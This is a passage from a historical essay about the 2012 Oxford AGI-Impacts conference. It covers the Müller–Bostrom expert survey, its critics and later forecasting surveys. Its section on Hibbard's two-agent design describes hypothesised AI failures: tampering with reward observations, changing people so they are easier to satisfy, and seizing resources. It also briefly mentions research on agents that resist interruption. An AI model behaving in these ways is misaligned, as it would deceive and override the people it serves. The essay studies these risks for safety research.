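Müller and Bostrom explained the difference over catastrophe as one between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones. This fits poorly with their own description of the AGI group, the vast majority of whom did technical work. Members of the two worried groups had also attended conferences run or hosted by Müller or Bostrom. The Oxford attendees had heard Bostrom's keynote on the control problem less than two weeks before the survey, and many had sat through two afternoons of talks on risk. Nobody polled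 them before the conference, so it is unclear from the survey whether they already held these views or formed them there.

### What the 18% means

The 18% figure for existential catastrophe from AI is the average of the probabilities that respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expect a catastrophe. The average would be 18% if everyone said 18%, or if a fifth said 90% and the rest said zero. The published tables don't show which of these is closer to the truth.

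The survey asked about the long-run impact of HLMI, a machine roughly as good as a typical worker. The other common misreading is that the answers were about superintelligence, and the paper itself gives this some support. Müller and Bostrom reported the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", and concluded that superintelligence was "quite possibly bad for humanity". Some respondents probably did have superintelligence in mind, since the previous question had just raised it, but others were thinking about how wealth would be distributed. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one anonymous respondent worried about a society where a few super-rich people owned the technology and the majority had to make do with very little. Another thought the biggest social problem would be how to distribute the wealth that machines produced. Somebody could reasonably call such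 a future "on balance bad" without expecting superintelligence.

### The people who would not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of AI whom Armstrong and his co-authors had judged largely right, was invited to take the survey because he was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He refused, telling the organisers that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". If other sceptics reacted in the same way, the survey would have missed the people most likely to answer "never".

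To test this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to take part. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's average, and the one from PT-AI gave a 50% date earlier than the group's mean but 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry about bias, but admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. It was also the wrong sample for the purpose, because someone who gives in to a personal email is unlikely to object as strongly as Dreyfus did, and the other 25 still didn't answer.

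Some sceptics did respond, and objected to the questionnaire in their comments. Tom Ziemke complained that the last two questions forced people who did not believe in HLMI to assume it would exist, which would make their answers hard to interpret. The results partly support his complaint, since about 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% said there would never be a 50% chance of HLMI.

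Mark Bishop, who later wrote the sceptical chapter in the 2016 book, suspected that the sample was too optimistic and thought the definition was unclear. A separate machine for each profession is a much easier goal than one machine that can do most of them, and Bishop could imagine only the easier one. He said this forced him to answer "never" and zero. An anonymous respondent wondered whether specialised systems had already met the definition, depending on how one divides work into professions. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant.

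Müller and Bostrom promised to put the raw data on a companion website, which would have let readers recalculate the medians excluding the Oxford group's responses. The results page at PT-AI now contains only a reference to their paper.

### Etzioni's poll

The best-known public attack came from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, after Bostrom had used the survey in his book *Superintelligence*. In March 2016 he had the main American AI association send one question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with a long record of contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results from 80 replies: nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups and, as BioEdge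 reported, concluded that 92% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He presented this as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), answered that Bostrom had asked respondents about a threat and Etzioni had not. More than half of Bostrom's TOP100 respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was still worried. They argued that a danger more than 25 years away can deserve attention now, as climate change does, and they saw no conflict between the dates from the two surveys.

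Etzioni's critics were right about the dates. The TOP100 group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2050 and superintelligence an even chance of following within 30 years, so most of its members would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" as well. The quarter who said "never" are harder to reconcile with the earlier survey. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI, which explains some of the difference, but the same difference would also appear if people like Dreyfus had stayed away from the earlier survey. Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed on the need for data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

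### Earlier and later surveys

Some earlier polls collected in Müller and Bostrom's paper had found very different expert opinion. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, and the most common answer was in more than 50 years. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for AI's 50th anniversary, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

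Polls at meetings on general AI gave much earlier dates. The median answers of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test (conversing so that a judge cannot tell it from a human) by 2040, and of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom's 35 respondents in 2011 chose 2050 for human-level AI. The polls worded their questions differently, but who was asked seems to have affected the answers at least as much.

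Later surveys drew on a wider population. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports its largest survey, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. That survey defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom's, since machines must "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

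According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project tries to avoid the problem that Dreyfus illustrates by writing to every author it can reach, offering payment, and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. The 2012 invitation, by contrast, told recipients that Bostrom would use the results in a book with "Dangers" in its subtitle. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of only 15%, lower than in three of the four 2012 groups. But 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left because they objected to the questions about extinction.

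| Survey | Respondents | What AI must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 responses from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 conference authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 conference authors | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | The same | 2047 |
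| AI safety summit, February 2026 | 59 attendees | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply | 2033 |

The wording of a question can move such dates by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the version that produces earlier dates. When the 2023 survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

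On superintelligence, the larger survey's estimate is closer to those of the groups that were not at Oxford. Its median chance of AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI was 60%, compared with 50% to 60% in those groups and 90% among the Oxford attendees. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out a similar pattern in the 2016 outcome figures, where the median chance of an extremely bad result was 5%, close to the mean of 8% in TOP100. The comparison is rough, because a few very high answers can pull up a mean. People often mistake the 18% for a share of respondents, which the 2023 survey also provides. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

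The February 2026 summit was more like the Oxford meeting. Its 59 respondents were drawn from leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, and on average they put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 34%. People who think this risk is small had little reason to attend, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. But short timelines are no longer confined to such groups. According to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most of the professionals surveyed expect AGI-like systems within a few years. AI Impacts has also published its 2024 survey, under the heading *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

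### The dates at the end of 2026

The 10% dates, between 2020 and 2024, passed without HLMI, which would happen nine times out of ten if the estimates were sound. The 50% dates are still at least 14 years away, but AI researchers' record on other forecasts can already be checked. Recent evidence strongly suggests that they have tended to predict advances later than they happened.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events), but they still expected slower progress than occurred. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one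 in September 2026, and the AI-produced proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on the difficult FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 thought that AI research would be among the last jobs to be automated, in about 80 years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

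None of this amounts to HLMI in the 2012 sense. Mathematics and programming are a small part of the work people do, and Todd found no large effects on employment or GDP so far. The lack of large economic effects is only weak evidence against HLMI, because the definition concerns what machines can do, not whether employers use them. But it would be hard to argue that AI can now do the work of a typical nurse, electrician or cook, and "most human professions" presumably includes many jobs like these.

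If progress continues at this pace, the Oxford attendees will prove closer on timing than the more cited researchers in TOP100, and their large share of the sample will have correctly pulled the combined date earlier. Bostrom had wanted to move it later. In a passage that Dafoe and Russell quoted against Etzioni, he wrote that the survey's medians did not have "enough probability mass on later arrival dates".

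## What did the conference do for the early AI safety field?

Bostrom used the survey in *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller, so the views of people who had been at Oxford reached far more readers than the conference did. Two other effects are equally well documented. The organisers presented arguments about safety to an audience of mostly people trying to build AGI, and the special issue gave authors a peer-reviewed place to publish on the subject. The journal *Minds and Machines* had already published two papers on it in 2012, Bostrom's on the motives of superintelligent machines and one he wrote with Armstrong and Sandberg on confining an AI.

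It is much harder to show that the meeting changed what anyone believed or worked on. Few participants seem to have written about the meeting afterwards. Bill Hibbard, whose paper at AGI-12 won the Singularity Institute's safety prize, was one who did.

### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Hibbard was an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), tried to design a powerful AI that would avoid several failures other researchers had predicted:

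- An agent that learns from rewards may tamper with its own observations, so that it sees a high reward whatever is happening in the world.
- The drives that Omohundro described can make a harmless-looking goal dangerous. In Bostrom's example, an AI that only wants to calculate pi destroys humanity to get more computing power.
- An agent whose goal is to satisfy people may change the people so that they are easier to satisfy.

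Like Bostrom in his keynote, Hibbard wanted the machine to learn human values instead of having them written into its code. He drew on machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had outperformed rules written by linguists. But learning values well required a powerful AI, which would be unsafe until it had learned them.

His solution was to split the job between two agents. The first watches people for a period set by its designers and builds a model of the world, including the values of each person in it, but does not act. Separate AI systems, each at about human level and assumed to be safe, talk to people on its behalf so that it can see how they respond. It then looks for the program q that maximises

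P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

Here h is the history of observations, P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce them, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Like AIXI, the agent favours simple explanations, but it settles on a single program with limited memory, which makes the search finite. A program that lists the observations reproduces them exactly, so if it is n bits long, it scores 4^(−n). Any longer program must score less, so the agent never has to consider one.

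Hibbard proved that this first agent would report its model accurately and do nothing else. It finishes observing before it starts to calculate, so no report can alter its observations, and only a better model can raise its score. It also doesn't predict what people will do with the report.

The second agent acts in the world, using the model to judge possible futures. It shows each future to a simulated version of every person and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It passes the ratings through a curve that is steeper at the low end and averages the results, so it gains more by helping people who are badly off. Taking resources from people would lower their ratings. Faking its own observations would not help the agent, because its goal depends on the modeled state of the world.

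To stop the agent from changing people, Hibbard had the simulated humans judge each future by the values they held when the agent started. He counted only the people alive at that point, since the agent could otherwise create new people who were easy to please. He thought the agent should update the values and the list of people from time to time, because values change and children are born, but he saw a risk in letting its goal change.

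Hibbard could not prove that the second agent would avoid all unintended behaviour, and he had no practical way to compute its decisions. He argued that it would at least never cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that future a rating close to zero. The argument holds only if the model of people is accurate. The scheme also needs safe, human-level AIs before it can begin, so it assumes that a large part of the problem is already solved. Hibbard thought the greater danger was that people would use advanced AI against each other in military and economic competition.

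### What came of the prize

The Singularity Institute gave Hibbard its $1,000 "Turing Prize" at the Oxford event. He also became one of its research associates during AGI-12, according to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page*. No other participant's career has such a well-documented link to the meeting, but Hibbard's relationship with the institute began earlier. According to the same page, a public dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, partly inspired his two AGI-12 papers. Hibbard had been writing about the ethics of AI since 2001.

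Hibbard was also not an AGI builder whom the conference had won over. "I'm not trying to create AI," he told Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*. He expected IBM, Google, the US military research agency DARPA or another well-resourced organisation to do that, and compared his own work to studying climate change.

In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that his 2012 paper had enjoyed a "moment of glory" and had since been "largely forgotten". He had just read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard matched each principle to a feature of his design and took the agreement as "a form of vindication", but he did not suggest that Russell had got the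 ideas from him.

Hibbard's proposal does resemble Russell's, but the two differ most in how they treat uncertainty. In Russell's proposal, the machine is still unsure of people's preferences while it acts, which gives it a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. Hibbard's second agent takes over only once the first has modelled everyone's preferences, so uncertainty restrains it less. Hibbard also admitted that he should have cited the research on inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell had pioneered for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

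### Organisers and speakers

Several people who helped run the conference went on to do prominent work in AI safety, but most had started before the conference. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, wrote that FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. At the 2011 AGI conference, Dewey had already presented a paper on how an agent could learn what to value. In 2015 he, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark published a list of research priorities for beneficial AI.

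Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had handled the logistics of the Oxford meetings, became the founding executive director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sandberg called him "instrumental in making it real". The conference cannot have prompted the plan for the Centre, because the Singularity Institute's December newsletter links to a news story about the Cambridge group's plans that was published on 26 November 2012, two weeks before the conference.

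Armstrong stayed at FHI, wrote a popular book called *Smarter Than Us* (2014), and worked on AI systems that accept correction. In 2016 he and Laurent Orseau published a paper on how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to resist. Orseau had presented work at AGI-12, so the two may have met there, but Sandberg's history does not connect the paper to the conference. The Singularity Institute later added a note to its newsletter saying that the findings of Armstrong's earlier study of AI predictions, written with Kaj Sotala, rest on an error in the dataset.

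Miles Brundage is the person whose path the conference most likely changed. When he gave his paper on machine ethics, he worked outside FHI. By April 2014 he was a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and FHI's Nick Beckstead interviewed him about responsible innovation, the study of how society can steer new technologies. Beckstead (2014) explained in *A conversation with Miles Brundage* that Dewey had recommended Brundage as someone who knew a lot about FHI's work. Brundage had talked with its staff and attended "an AGI workshop at FHI", which was probably the 2012 conference.

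FHI offered Brundage a fellowship just after he defended his dissertation proposal, according to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017). REF 2021's *AI*, part of Oxford's submission to a national research assessment, dates his employment from July 2016. By his account, he worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. He now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of advanced AI, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*. Beckstead's notes do not record how Dewey knew him, and FHI did not hire him for another two years, so it is unclear whether his talk in Oxford led to the fellowship.

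Brundage's interview is also evidence that FHI had reached few people. He guessed that most researchers in his area had never heard of the institute or lumped it in with futurology. They were "not very interested" in existential risk from AI, and tended to treat apocalyptic predictions as something for sociologists to explain.

### The retreat from "singularity"

Müller thought the word "singularity" had lost its standing among academics, based on both the submissions and the special issue. None of the issue's contributors used the word for the future of AI, preferring more specific terms such as "intelligence explosion", "superintelligence" and "AGI". He named one notable exception, a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers and the debate that followed it.

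In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller gave two main reasons. Discussions of the singularity were driven by conviction and fervour, which encouraged amateurs and led to vitriolic exchanges, even in respectable publications. The word "singularity" was also tied to transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings with technology) and to Kurzweil, whose predictions Müller thought ignored the difficulties and risks of AI, for example by equating intelligence with computing power.

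Müller's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. The authors were answering a call for papers about AGI and "superintelligent machines", so they may just have used the organisers' terms. Müller also mentioned that the Singularity Institute had changed its name, but the institute explained that it had sold its Singularity Summit to Singularity University and agreed to take a new name to "reduce brand confusion". The word "singularity" did return in the 2016 book, in Bishop's chapter, but Müller pointed out that Bishop used it only to criticise the idea. Müller never claimed that the conference had caused the change.

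### Other reasons for the field's growth

In the Singularity Institute's newsletter for December, the month of the conference, Muehlhauser announced the institute's biggest shift in operations since 2006. For 12 years it had focused on building a movement through the Summit, the web forum Less Wrong and other programmes. It now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, and from 2013 it would spend a much larger share of its money on research. Most of the proceeds from the Summit were to go into a fund for a team working on "Friendly AI", its term for AI with safe goals.

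Muehlhauser did not connect this decision with the Oxford conference, though the two were close in time, and the institute had already begun to work in the new way. In November it had brought four people to Berkeley for a week of mathematics on Friendly AI, including the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, later a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. They estimated that their result was enough for one to three papers. The newsletter named four new research associates. Two of them had been at that workshop, and Hibbard was the only one it linked to the Oxford conference.

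In 2013 an FHI staff member wrote in the comments on *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* that the institute was too busy to hold another conference that winter but expected to continue holding one every two years, though this was not "set in stone". The next would have fallen around the end of 2014. Sandberg's history mentions no third conference, so the series seems to have ended with the second.

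Two later conferences were loosely its successors. In September 2013 FHI hosted the next of Müller's conferences on the philosophy and theory of AI, with Russell as keynote speaker. From 2 to 5 January 2015, about when FHI's own meeting would have been due, a new organisation, the Future of Life Institute, held a conference in Puerto Rico on AI's opportunities and risks. The institute wrote that the conference brought together "many of the world's leading AI builders from academia and industry" (Future of Life Institute 2015). AGI-Impacts had also tried to put safety questions to AI builders, but they were a much more marginal group.

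Bostrom's book is another explanation for the field's growth, and the book owed little to the conference beyond the survey data. According to Sandberg, it began in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risk, and an early manuscript was already circulating at FHI's conference in January 2011. FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. The Oxford Martin School had given FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and in 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy made a single grant of £13.3 million. Müller had reason to promote his own conference, but when he explained in 2016 why the idea of existential risk from AI had spread, he credited Bostrom's book, public warnings by Russell and Stephen Hawking, and the press coverage that followed.

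Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, probably mattered at least as much. Sandberg wrote that FHI had been unusual in expecting AI to transform the world fairly soon, and that the surprising progress of the 2010s partly vindicated it. That progress did little for the Oxford meeting's reputation. Neural networks had barely featured at AGI-12, so most of the people who heard the warnings there weren't working on the technology that soon made those warnings seem urgent.

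### FHI's closure and its histories

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, blamed "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but admitted that FHI had put too little effort into its relations with the university.

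His history, published the same year, is the closest thing to an official assessment of the conference, where he had also spoken. He gave it two sentences, which record when it took place and that it followed the 2011 conference, and he did not say that it had any effect. He gave other events more credit, calling FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks "an important milestone" in building an academic community and the Puerto Rico meeting "influential". He dated the start of FHI's turn towards AI to the 2011 conference, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind had spoken. He did credit Müller with much of the success of the AI conferences as a group.

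Another retrospective, *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, names *Superintelligence* as the institute's most notable achievement between 2011 and 2015. The institute's closing page lists eight key papers on AI safety, including the Müller and Bostrom survey. No article from the special issue appears on the page.
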